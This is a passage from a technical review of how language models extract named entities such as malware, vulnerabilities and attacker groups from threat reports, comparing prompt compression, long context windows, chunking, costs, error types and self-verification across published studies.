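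Copying works less well when no single passage contains the fact. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) notes this problem for information scattered across a long document or dependent on the structure of a table. Its system therefore has a model write out the combined evidence, much as aCTIon's key-facts method did for PlugX. This recovers connections that copying misses, but brings back the risk that the model will reword them wrongly.

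### Deleting words

Selective Context and LLMLingua, two well-known methods of deleting words, use a language model to estimate how much information each part of the text carries. The usual measure is self-information:

I(*w*) = −log₂ P(*w* | the preceding words)

A word with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and a name with a probability of one in a million carries about 20. The program deletes the parts with the lowest values, so it tends to keep unusual names, at least on first mention. But a predictable word can still be essential, like the "no" in "no code in common".

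*Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that never deletes negations and protects the names of people, places and organisations. The names of malware and drugs fall outside those categories, and to protect them, an extraction pipeline would need to recognise the names it is trying to find.

Deleting individual characters is riskier still. In *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026), a program removed characters from a text and a language model reconstructed it. When the program deleted characters evenly, names quickly disappeared from the shortened text. The reconstructions could be fluent but contain factual errors, and a standard measure of similarity in meaning barely reflected these errors.

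Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, compared six condensing methods, most of which delete words. They checked 120 responses per type of task by hand and found two main causes of hallucination. Sometimes condensing changed the meaning of the text. The more common cause was information loss, where condensing left gaps or incomplete sentences and the model filled them in. In a two-step pipeline, if the condensing pass omits something, the extraction pass can therefore invent an entity to fill the gap.

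Zhang and colleagues conclude that every method increased hallucination, but their results for questions about long documents are more mixed. The share of answers with at least one hallucination fell from 33% with the full text to 24% with LongLLMLingua, a version of LLMLingua for long inputs. However, the average share of hallucinated statements in an answer rose from 8% to 12%, so hallucinations made up a larger share of the answers that contained any.

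How much a program deletes also matters. In *Understanding and Improving Information Preservation in Prompt Compression for LLMs*, Łajewska, Hardalov and colleagues (2025) tested LLMLingua with the small model Mistral-7B. They measured groundedness, or how well the source supports the claims in the model's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. For summaries of scientific papers, groundedness fell from 0.97 with the full text to 0.62 after LLMLingua cut the input to about a twentieth of its length. It stayed at 0.75 on a version of HotpotQA with only the relevant paragraphs, but LLMLingua shortened the average input there only from 341 words to 312.

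Lee and colleagues found the largest distortions with a method that only deletes words. When LLMLingua cut the company filings to 4% of their length, the prediction changed in 49.8% of cases, compared with 31.5% for summaries of about the same length. Deleting words leaves fragments where a summary could combine several sentences into one.

### Compressing text into vectors

Vector methods can shorten the input even further. Łajewska and colleagues tested xRAG, which turns a passage into one vector that takes up the space of a single token. An encoder computes an embedding of the passage, and a small trained component converts it into a form the answering model can use. For summaries of scientific papers, xRAG's groundedness was 0.39, well below LLMLingua's 0.62. On the full version of HotpotQA, xRAG scored higher than LLMLingua, 0.52 to 0.45.

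Since people can't read a vector directly, the researchers asked the model to reconstruct the original passage from it and counted how many entities reappeared. On texts outside xRAG's training data, 28% of entities did. Using a separate vector for each sentence lowered this to 19%, because the model had not learned to combine several vectors. The model mostly recovered the general topic and lost the names, dates and numbers.

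Łajewska and colleagues then retrained xRAG, first on single sentences and then on passages with one vector per sentence. In that setting, the share of entities that reappeared rose from 13% to 50%, and the share of plain numbers rose from 9% to 50%. They did not run this test on LLMLingua, whose output is ordinary text that a person can inspect.

Reconstruction may understate what a vector contains, because a model that omits a name when it rewrites the whole passage might still give that name in answer to a direct question. But if half the entities really are missing from the vector, recall cannot exceed 50%, which is far too low for filling in records.

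### Condensing with the question in view

A condensing method can be tailored to the user's question or work the same way on every document. Nothing in a general summary prompt like aCTIon's directs the model to keep GlassMoth. If the prompt is to extract every program the attackers used, even a brief mention is relevant.

LongLLMLingua uses the question to decide which words to delete, while LLMLingua does not. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, this made little difference on ordinary questions about a single long document, where the F1 score was 0.30 with LongLLMLingua, 0.29 with LLMLingua and 0.15 with the full text. On artificial tasks, which include finding the one paragraph that matches a description, accuracy was 58% with LongLLMLingua, 13% with LLMLingua and 17% with the full text. LongLLMLingua also reorders the documents, so its use of the question may not explain the whole difference.

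*Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) describes how to train a model to condense a document to answer a given question. In one example, the source is 17,688 tokens long and the question is whether oven cleaner is safe to use on an appliance. The pipeline that prepares the training data splits the question into how the manual classifies this use and what that classification means. It extracts a fact for each part, links both facts to the source and writes a short summary from them. It then checks whether the summary alone is enough to answer the question.

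The drawback is that each new question needs its own condensing pass. With three chunks and three questions, the Norvik pipeline would make nine condensing calls instead of three. A single prompt that covers all the questions needs fewer calls but is less focused. Circi and colleagues used one broad prompt for all 14 fields in their records, which may have contributed to the loss of dates and references.

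A model that knows the question may also start to answer it while condensing. In an example from Tungsununtham and colleagues, the question depended on which 1994 superhero film the actor Ben Stein appeared in. He was in *The Mask*, directed by Charles Russell, but Recomp's 20-token summary placed him in *The Shadow*, directed by Russell Mulcahy. The answering model saw only that summary and named Mulcahy. The same model answered correctly when it saw EFFCOMP's output, which copied the sentences about Stein and *The Mask* from the source.

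## Do larger context windows make the condensing pass unnecessary?

aCTIon condensed reports partly because many of them did not fit into a window of 4,000 tokens. The leading models of late 2026 can take in hundreds of such reports in one call, so they no longer need summaries for that purpose. But the summaries also raised precision on malware, apparently because they dropped background mentions, and a larger window still lets those in. A condensing pass is now useful only if a model works better from a selection than from the whole document. Experiments show that this can happen with very long inputs and with inputs full of similar facts. At the length of an ordinary threat report, the benefit is much less certain.

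### Current windows

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's context window as 1,050,000 tokens. An answer can take up to 128,000 of these, which leaves 922,000 for the input. *GPT-6.2 Astra*, from the software directory TrustList, lists the same limits for the version OpenAI released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of 1 million tokens, and Google Cloud's *Long context* gives the same figure as the standard for Gemini models.

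The average report in the NEC collection has 2,134 words, or about 2,850 tokens, so more than 320 of them would fit in one GPT-6 Astra call. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a range of 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens, so a window of 1 million tokens would hold between 280 and 375 reports. All 204 reports in the collection come to about 580,000 tokens and would fit in one call. The 350 longer reports that Mezzi and colleagues collected come to about 1.4 million tokens and would need two calls. The full Norvik report, at 8,530 tokens, takes up less than 1% of the window.

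Google Cloud also advertises "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)" for these long inputs, where retrieval means finding a particular piece of information in the text. Extraction is harder because the model has to find an unknown number of programs and decide which belong to the attack.

### Accuracy on longer inputs

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A program filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn them into documents, so the right answers were known in advance and no person or model had to judge the responses. Some questions asked for a fact from one document, and others required the model to count, compare or list facts across several. Trap questions asked about things that the documents did not contain, so any specific answer was a fabrication.

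Roig tested 26 of the models with both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents. The other nine did not support the longer input, so an organisation that runs a model on its own computers may still face a small window. Among the 26, the median drop in accuracy was 10.4 percentage points, and 19 models fabricated answers more often with the longer input. Eleven models also took the test at 200,000 tokens. These three show how much the results varied:

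| Model | Accuracy at 32,000 / 128,000 / 200,000 tokens | Fabrication at 32,000 / 128,000 / 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94% / 88% / 83% | 7% / 8% / 11% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93% / 86% / 38% | 7% / 14% / 72% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87% / 64% / 62% | 29% / 39% / 43% |

Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6 are almost equally accurate at 32,000 tokens and still close at 128,000. At 200,000, which both models officially support, GLM 4.6 invents answers to most of the trap questions. Anyone planning to use inputs that long would have to test the model at that length, because the advertised window and shorter tests don't reveal the problem.

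Accuracy fell most on questions that combined several facts. With 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B still answered 82% of the single-document questions correctly, but its score on the combined questions had fallen from 93% to 61%. Listing all the malware in a report is like answering a combined question, because one missed name leaves the list incomplete.

A model can also be good at finding facts and still make up answers that the text doesn't contain. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly but fabricated answers to 53% of the trap questions, which the text doesn't answer. This matters for threat reports because a quarter of the NEC records list no malware, so "Which malware did the attackers use?" is a trap question for those reports.

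Setting the temperature to zero may make matters worse. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, and developers often use zero for extraction to get consistent answers. On the longer inputs, models were most likely to repeat themselves endlessly at temperature zero, in some cases 48 times as often as at temperature one.

None of this is strong evidence for condensing the Norvik report, which is about a quarter as long as Roig's shortest input. The best model, GLM 4.5, scored 97% at that shortest length. Roig did not test the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The longer inputs contained more documents and therefore more facts that resembled the right answer, so the study does not separate the effect of length from that of similar facts.

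### Length or competing material?

Two other studies tried to separate them and came to different conclusions. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the information and the question in short problems. When they first used essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still find the information, copying out the original text without error for 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Yet its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%.

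The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace, and accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler so that the model could not read it, which left only the distance between the information and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's MMLU score fell from 63% to 42%. The researchers concluded that length by itself harms performance.

The closed models mostly lost less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics problems and 1 point on MMLU. Gemini 2.0 lost 4 points on MMLU and gained 6 in mathematics. But Claude's MMLU score fell from 82% to 15%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so Claude probably often failed to give a usable answer. Its figures may be unreliable, though, because the paper lists identical results for two of the four tasks.

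Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes the conclusion for retrieval. Each test input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. Liu kept the input length and the statement's position fixed and changed only the surrounding text. With neutral filler, such as random words or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the filler was similar statements about secret codes, accuracy fell to 11–21%.

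Most of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave a different code for the same river. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models Liu tested were right 97% to 100% of the time when there were no such statements, but only 25% to 52% of the time when there was at least one. Statements that gave codes for other things lowered accuracy far less.

Liu explains this with attention, the weights by which a model decides how much each earlier token influences the next one. The weights add up to 1, so tokens compete for them. If the evidence has the score *s*\* and the other tokens have scores *s*ⱼ, the evidence receives the share

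*a*\* = exp(*s*\*) ÷ (exp(*s*\*) + Σ exp(*s*ⱼ))

Suppose exp(*s*\*) is 1,000 and there are a thousand neutral tokens with a value of 0.1 each. Together they add 100 to the denominator, so the evidence gets 1,000 ÷ 1,100, or 91% of the attention. Adding one rival with a value of 900 reduces that share to 1,000 ÷ 2,000, or 50%. In Liu's measurements, attention on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while input length explained 2% to 8%.

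Liu also found that at 32,000 tokens, masked filler lowered Qwen's retrieval accuracy by 46 points, while the same filler left visible did not lower it. Masking leaves a long gap in the token numbering that does not occur in training, and this gap may cause the drop. Whitespace is also a poor substitute for neutral text. On MMLU, about 4,000 tokens of whitespace reduced Qwen's score from 59% to 36%, while neutral text reduced it only to 58%.

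This weakens but does not refute two of the three experiments by Du and colleagues. Liu reproduced the masking loss on MMLU but did not test visible neutral text there beyond 4,000 tokens, and accepts that length may still harm reasoning. The retrieval results come from one artificial task and models with at most 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the models companies sell for document work.

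Extraction requires both abilities, since a model has to find the names and then reason about their role. The Norvik report contains little of the material that did the most harm in Liu's test. It names DuskLocker, but it doesn't state that the attackers used DuskLocker instead of SaltCrab. A call with all 204 NEC reports would contain more of that material, because each report would give its own answer about which malware the attackers used. So even if hundreds of reports fit into a window, that isn't a good reason to put them all in one call.

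Sending all 204 reports in one call would also cost more. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra but doubles the price for the whole request if the input exceeds 272,000 tokens. The single call would cost about $11.60, compared with about $6.40 for separate calls, even with 300 tokens of instructions repeated in each.

None of these three studies tested a frontier model from late 2026. The most recent closed model with relevant results is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did better with EFFCOMP's selected sentences than with the full text. Newer models may have less trouble with long inputs, but a high retrieval score would not show whether they still do better with selected text.

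### One call compared with several

If irrelevant text harms a model's reasoning, a second call without that text should help. Du and colleagues used a two-step pipeline in which the condensing pass copied out the relevant passages instead of summarising them, and the model then solved the problem in a new call that contained only those passages.

The method raised Mistral 7B's score on mathematics problems from 36% to 67% with about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler. Copying also raised the score from 71% to 76% without filler, so some of the gain had nothing to do with length. GPT-4o improved less on a more realistic test, in which the answer was in one or more of many documents. On the harder of two question sets, its score rose from 68% to 72% with 32,000 tokens and from 63% to 65% with 128,000. On the easier set, it stayed at 88% with 128,000 tokens.

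The researchers left the open models out of that more realistic test because the models often failed to find the right passages, which made their answers worse than with a single call. Copying therefore helps a model that can find the evidence but has trouble using it. If the model cannot find the evidence, the second call lacks what it needs to answer the question.

*Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning* (Du, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compares one call with two more directly. Models picked out 30 important sentences as highlights and wrote a summary based on them, either in a single call or in two. In the two-call version, the second call received the highlights together with the original document. The table gives the results on long US government reports. The consistency score comes from a program that checks whether sentences in the source support the summary.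 To measure supported facts, GPT-4o mini checked each fact in the summary against the source.

| Model | Measure | Plain summary | Highlights and summary in one call | Highlights and summary in two calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Consistency | 53 | 59 | 66 |
| | Supported facts | 79% | 88% | 83% |
| Qwen3 8B | Consistency | 48 | 47 | 66 |
| | Supported facts | 90% | 86% | 91% |
| Qwen3 32B | Consistency | 48 | 50 | 61 |
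| | Supported facts | 90% | 86% | 90% |

Two calls scored clearly higher on consistency but barely changed the Qwen models' results on supported facts, a measure closer to precision in extraction. On that measure, Llama did best with a single call with highlights, though its summaries were about a third shorter than those from two calls and so had less room for error. The researchers judged the two versions about equal on meeting transcripts. They suggest that a separate selection step helps most with dense documents, which would include many threat reports. However, they tested summaries, not lists of entities, and their largest model had 32 billion parameters.

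*Uncovering Reliable Indicators* (Froudakis, Avgetidis and colleagues, 2025) presents LANCE, a system that extracts indicators of compromise from threat reports. These indicators are technical traces that point to an attack, such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints. A program, not a model, collects every string that has the right format. It then cuts the report into segments of about 8,000 characters, each of which overlaps the next by half. GPT-4o receives each segment with the strings found in it and labels each string as malicious or not, with a reason. Since most strings appear in more than one segment, the system combines the labels by vote.

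On 50 reports, LANCE had an F1 of 0.976. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to extract the traces with one plain prompt for each type, the F1 was 0.669. The plain prompts did worst on web addresses (0.34) and domain names (0.52). Reports contain many harmless examples of both, such as links to github.com.

This is the largest advantage for a staged pipeline in any of these comparisons, but it has several possible causes. LANCE added the format search, the segments, the vote and much more detailed instructions, and the researchers did not test them separately. Better instructions alone might have closed much of the gap. The test also favoured LANCE. The gold annotation covered only strings that LANCE's own search program had found, so LANCE was not penalised for traces the program missed. For half of the reports, the analysts who prepared the gold annotation could also see LANCE's labels. Seeing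 the labels probably explains little of the gap, since the same pipeline with Google's Gemma 3 had an F1 of 0.98 on the other half.

LANCE's division of work could be useful elsewhere. Its first step aims for high recall and lets in many harmless strings, and its second restores precision. The model cannot add an invented address, because it only labels strings that a program has copied from the report. Malware names are harder to handle this way because they have no fixed format. A search for capital letters in the middle of a word would find PaperLatch and GlassMoth but miss Babuk.

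### Alternatives that keep the original wording

A pipeline can reduce what the model reads in each call without asking it to rewrite anything. The simplest way is to split the document into overlapping segments. In LANCE, any passage up to half a segment long appears whole in at least one segment, so a cut cannot separate a name from an explanation that close to it. The overlap does not help if the explanation is several pages away. If the Norvik report introduced DuskLocker as a rival gang's program on page 2 and mentioned it without comment on page 9, a model that read only page 9 might take it for part of the attack. A vote across segments could correct the mistake, but only if enough of the others made DuskLocker's role clear.

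Retrieval goes further and passes on only the chunks that best match a search query. Circi and colleagues found that this identified regulations better but lost some of their details. A search might similarly leave out GlassMoth, because the sentence that names it does not contain the words "malware" or "attack" and so might rank below several paragraphs on Grey Heron's earlier campaigns.

Giving the model the highlights alongside the original document avoids this loss. The model first chooses the important sentences, as in the two-call method for government reports, and then receives them with the full document. If the highlights leave out GlassMoth, the model can still find the name in the original. But the second call is longer than the first, so this method gives up any benefit of a short input. In that experiment, the model was also told to base its summary only on the highlights. An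 extraction prompt would instead need to instruct the model to use the highlights as a guide and extract from the whole report.

### Costs on the Norvik report

The methods also differ in price. Suppose that an analyst wants only the list of malware from the 8,530-token Norvik report. Every call includes 300 tokens of instructions and definitions, and every list takes up 200 tokens. The summary is a fifth of the report's length, and the copied passages or highlights come to 800 tokens. The overlapping chunks have 2,000 tokens, about the size of LANCE's segments, and the search returns ten chunks of 256 tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, which leads to these costs:

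| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then extract from ten chunks | 1 | 2,860 | 200 | 3.1 cents |
| Extract from the whole report | 1 | 8,830 | 200 | 7.9 cents |
| Copy passages, then extract from them alone | 2 | 9,930 | 1,000 | 11.9 cents |
| Summarise, then extract from the summary | 2 | 10,836 | 1,906 | 16.3 cents |
| Choose highlights, then extract from them and the report | 2 | 18,460 | 1,000 | 18.8 cents |
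| Extract from overlapping chunks | 8 | 17,930 | 1,600 | 20.7 cents |

The figures leave out the small cost of the search and any tokens the model uses to reason before it answers. Summarising costs about twice as much as a single call, mainly because output tokens are five times as expensive as input tokens. For one report, even the most expensive method costs little compared with an analyst's time. Across 100,000 reports, the difference in cost between using the whole report and using overlapping chunks would be about $12,800.

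A summary can save money if the analyst has many questions, because the model writes it once and then reads only its 1,706 tokens for each question. Ten questions would cost about 38 cents with a summary and 79 cents with the whole report. But developers now offer prompt caching, which stores text that several calls share. Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to store the text and $0.20 per million to read it again. With caching, ten questions would cost about 20 cents using the whole report and 26 cents using a summary, which the model still has to write first. For a report of this length, a summary has to improve the answers to be worth paying for.

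## Are invented entities the main error in extraction from long documents?

Even when the whole report fits in the context window, models make many mistakes in extraction. Mezzi and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 the 350 threat reports in their collection, which average 3,009 words. The longest is about 27,800 tokens, and the smallest of the three windows holds 128,000, so no report needed condensing or splitting. Each model had to name the group behind the attack, the date it began, the vulnerabilities (software flaws) that the group exploited, and the attack vector, or way in, such as an infected email attachment. The ranges in the table cover the three models, without fine-tuning or worked examples in the prompt:

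| Wanted item | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 |
| Vulnerabilities | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Attack vector | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 |

Precision equals recall in the first two rows, apparently because each report has exactly one right answer, so a wrong answer lowers both equally. The campaign scores are 12 to 15 points below the group scores, probably because the models often picked the wrong date from the many in a report.

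Three of the four earlier studies with inputs averaging 18 to 106 words reported precision of 0.83 to 0.89, while Mezzi and colleagues give 0.76 for their full reports. The tasks also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. But an 18-word sentence has little room for a second group or an older attack, so a model that lists the names in it will usually be right.

Mezzi and colleagues attribute the errors to such background material, though they did not count the errors by type. This explanation fits their results for attack vectors, where precision was lowest even though the prompt gave the models a fixed list to choose from, which left little opportunity to invent one.

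### Sorting the false positives

In October 2026, Qian did count the errors, using 315 reports from the same collection. Two low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, extracted groups, vulnerabilities and attack techniques. These are the results for the 93 test reports:

| Wanted item | DeepSeek: precision / recall | GLM: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 0.34 / 0.96 | 0.28 / 0.98 |
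| Vulnerabilities | 0.06 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.88 |
| Techniques | 0.30 / 0.81 | 0.17 / 0.81 |

The models found most of the right answers but added many wrong ones. Vulnerabilities have standard codes, such as CVE-2014-6321. GLM returned an average of 15.1 codes per report, but the gold annotation never listed more than two. One correct code in fifteen gives a precision of 0.07. A more capable model, GPT-6.1-Sol, did no better on vulnerabilities, with a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.90.

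To find out what the wrong answers were, Qian first had a program search each report for every extracted name. Two other language models then judged whether each of 360 sampled items belonged to the attack in question, and a third settled their disagreements. The sample deliberately included every false positive that the program could not find in the text. These made up 10.3% of the sample but only 1.2% of all extracted items, after weighting each sampled item by how many others it stood for.

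| Type of item | Number in sample | Weighted share | Share of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background mention | 134 | 65.6% | 75% |
| Relevant, but not in the gold annotation | 120 | 19.9% | 23% |
| No support in the text | 37 | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Unresolved, or relation wrong | 6 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Matches the gold annotation | 63 | 12.7% | – |

Qian presents the weighted shares as a breakdown of the false positives, but they include the 12.7% of items that match the gold annotation. The last column excludes these matches. By either count, background mentions are more than fifty times as common as names without support in the text.

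The figure for unsupported names is the most reliable because it comes from a text search, though the search was lenient, so the true share may be somewhat higher. The split between background and relevant items is less certain because the judges were language models making the same kind of decision that the extraction models got wrong. Agreement between the two judges was 0.79 without the borderline cases and 0.68 with them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

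The overall figure also combines types of entity with different results. Most of the false positives are probably vulnerability codes, because the models listed so many of them. Codes are also easy to copy exactly, and for both low-cost models, more than 99% of the wrong codes appeared in the report. Across models and entity types, the share of unsupported items ranged from 0.2% to 11.2%.

Qian repeated the analysis on 30 reports from 2022 to 2025. Background mentions were again the largest group, at 51.2% of the false positives, though the judges agreed less often.

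### When the gold annotation lists only the main entities

Mezzi and colleagues report a precision of about 0.7 for vulnerabilities, while Qian, a year later, reports about 0.07 on reports from the same collection. The studies measured precision differently, so the gap doesn't show that models got worse. Qian counted every name a model extracted as an answer, although the gold annotation listed only the primary entities of each attack. According to Qian, the earlier study matched primary entities only. Mezzi and colleagues also defined an attack vector as the technique used to exploit a vulnerability, while Qian defined it as the technique used to gain initial access.

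In Qian's breakdown, only 12.7% of the extracted items match the gold annotation, but the judges considered 29.9% relevant to the attack. This includes 10.0% that were in the gold annotation and 19.9% that were not. The judges rejected the other 2.7% that matched, so the gold annotation may contain mistakes as well as gaps. A complete gold annotation would more than double precision, but about 70% of the items would still be wrong.

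Some of the mismatch comes from the prompt. When Qian asked for only the primary entities, the average F1 per report for groups rose from 0.68 to 0.79 with DeepSeek and from 0.64 to 0.80 with GLM, but for vulnerabilities it rose by less than 0.02. Limiting DeepSeek to three entities raised its precision on vulnerabilities from 0.06 to 0.38 but left the average F1 per report almost unchanged, because the limit shortened the longest lists without making the model better at choosing the right codes.

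Scoring can also count a correct answer as an error when an entity has several names. For example, a model might answer Winnti Group where the gold annotation is APT41, another name for the same attackers. Accepting such aliases raised DeepSeek's average F1 for groups by 0.15.

Reference answers can miss information in research papers as well as in threat reports. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), four models answered questions about 24 full research papers on a virus that may cause breast cancer. Their free-text answers contained 246 pieces of information that three experts had not given. The researchers checked these against the papers and found support for 237. The other nine were invented or distorted, and all came from the two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. Omissions were far more common, with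 265 across the four models.

### Where models invent more often

Some studies report much more invention. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 1,900 German reports on thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a blood clot from an artery in the brain, and tested them on another 100. The models read the detailed findings and wrote the short assessment that normally follows. Radiologists checked the assessments from the four best models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and found hallucinations in 23 to 25 of each model's 100.

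The most common hallucination was the wrong side of the body (45%), followed by the wrong blood vessel (31%). For example, Mistral 7B described a pericallosal artery that was not in the findings, which is an invented entity. Writing "left" instead of "right" is closer to a wrong relation, so the rate of invented entities was well below 23%.

The training may have encouraged guessing. The models learned to imitate assessments by doctors who knew more about each case than the findings contained. The prompt also told them to pay particular attention to a score for restored blood flow, which was missing from the findings in 17 of the 100 test cases.

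The form of the output probably matters too. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models in the thrombectomy study, to copy out a sentence and put brackets around the names in it. The model never produced a name that wasn't in the sentence. In 38% of its errors, it gave a name the wrong type, such as a place instead of an organisation, and in another 25% it marked a phrase it should not have marked at all. Short sentences are easier than medical reports, but the result shows that a small model need not invent names if its output stays close to the source.

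Weaker models do invent more when they have more freedom. Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ConstructCIE*, asked five models to extract the passages that explain why an accident happened, from a collection of 530 reports on US construction sites. The table shows the share of each model's errors that were invented passages, depending on whether it handled all the causes together or one at a time:

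| Model | All causes together | One cause at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.8% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 19.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.9% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.4% | 2.0% |

Within each family, the larger models invented less. But Qwen3.5 9B, a newer model, did much better than a Llama model almost eight times its size. Its most common error was choosing a real passage that was not a right answer. Some of the apparent inventions may be paraphrases, because Nguyen and colleagues counted any passage as invented if they could not find it word for word in the report.

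The questions may explain why the Llama models did worse when asked about one cause at a time. A model first decides whether a kind of cause is present and then has to supply the passage. If it wrongly answers yes, it is then asked for a passage that doesn't exist. This can happen often because some causes are rare. For example, only 6.4% of the reports mention a failure by management.

In *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data*, Grothey, Odenkirchen and colleagues (2025) asked models for eleven facts about prostate cancer, such as the tumour's stage, from ten pathology reports that contained none of them. "Not mentioned" was always the right answer, and the prompt allowed it. GPT-4 never invented a fact, while Llama 3 70B did so in 2% of its answers and Llama 3 8B in 6%. The older Llama 2 models did much worse. Long inputs make the problem worse,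 as Roig's trap questions showed.

Even strong models invent answers when they have to rely on memory. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), models had to give the catalogue code for each medical concept in a text that contained no codes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had hallucination rates of 11% to 19%. When GPT-5.2 could use codes retrieved from the catalogue, its rate fell to zero, but its precision was only 16%, so most of its codes were real but wrong. The paper comes from emtelligent, whose own product had the best scores in the comparison.

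### Counting items or documents

Qian's 1.2% and the 23% to 25% in the thrombectomy study are further apart than the underlying error rates may be, because Qian counted single items and Eminovic and colleagues counted whole summaries. If each item has a 1.2% chance of being unsupported, and the chances are independent, the probability that a list of twenty items contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.012)²⁰ = 21%

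Twenty is a realistic number, since GLM returned about fifteen vulnerability codes per report in addition to groups and techniques.

The same arithmetic applies to free text. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models. The hallucination rate was 1.47% and the omission rate was 3.45%. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination, about 26% of twenty-sentence notes would contain at least one.

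These estimates are probably too high, because hallucinations tend to occur together. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), 12 of 40 answers about a set of documents contained hallucinations, and those from Gemini contained four on average. Still, if about 1% of extracted items are invented, a sizeable share of the documents can be affected. Invented entities are a small part of the errors in Qian's test, but an analyst who reads several reports a day could encounter one regularly.

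### What a search for the name can catch

Checking only whether each extracted name appears in the text would have barely improved the precision of Qian's models. Of 1,000 extracted items, 127 match the gold annotation and 12 have no support in the text. Removing those 12 raises precision from 12.7% to 12.9%. The 656 background mentions would all pass this check, as would LockBit 2.0 in the HelloXD report.

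The check would also reject some correct answers. Five reports on the Gamaredon Group refer to the attackers' campaign only as "Operation Armageddon", so the group's correct name is not in the text. The correct name of a technique can also be missing, as when a report describes a "Spearphishing Link" as a "malicious hyperlink in the email attachment". A text search would reject every medical code, so the program would have to look the codes up in the catalogue instead.

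A text search could be very useful with a weak model. When Llama 3.2 3B handles one cause at a time, the search could remove up to 87% of its wrong passages, compared with 2% for Qwen3.5 27B. A further call to a model is worthwhile only if it can judge whether a name that does appear in the report belongs to the attack, which a text search cannot do.

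## How does self-verification work, and when does it improve extraction?

Background mentions were the main error in Qian's test, and removing them requires judging what a passage means. In self-verification, the same model that made the list makes that judgment.

The method assumes that checking an item is easier than producing the list. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 65B, an early open model from Meta, for lists such as politicians born in Boston. Only about 17% of the names were right, but when they asked a separate question about each person, the model answered about 70% correctly. So it often knew a fact that it had failed to use when it wrote the list. The model was working from memory, though, and the gap may be smaller or absent when a model extracts from a document.

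### Extract, search again, quote, prune

Gero and colleagues tested self-verification on medical texts in 2023 with four kinds of call to the same model. Their example is a clinical note with two diagnoses, hypertension and a mass on the right adrenal gland:

1. **Extraction.** The model lists the diagnoses, but finds only hypertension.
2. **Omission.** A new prompt asks what is missing. The model adds the adrenal mass, which is right, and liver fibrosis, which is wrong.
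3. **Evidence.** The model quotes a passage for each diagnosis. The quote for liver fibrosis shows that it was ruled out.
4. **Pruning.** The model reads the list with the quotes and removes liver fibrosis.

A text search would have accepted liver fibrosis because the note mentions it. When the model decides whether to keep the diagnosis, the quote places the words that rule it out right beside it, and a person can check the same quote in seconds. But in this example, pruning removed an error that the omission step had introduced.

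The researchers tested three OpenAI models on several tasks. For inputs longer than 2,000 characters, they ran the omission prompt at least five times and stopped only when a run produced nothing new.

| Task | Gain in F1 across the three models |
|---|---|
| Treatments compared in a clinical trial | 0.063 to 0.114 |
| Names of medications | 0.006 to 0.026 |
| Diagnosis and procedure codes (three sets of records) | 0.004 to 0.046 |

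Gero and colleagues report an average gain of 0.056. The fifteen results behind this table average 0.035, and their median is 0.026, about half the published average. The difference probably comes from an additional task, deciding whether a patient was still taking each drug, where GPT-4 gained more than 0.3.

An ablation shows what the steps contributed. It used GPT-3.5 for medications, in snippets of a few sentences, and GPT-4 for codes, in hospital discharge summaries that averaged 1,400 words:

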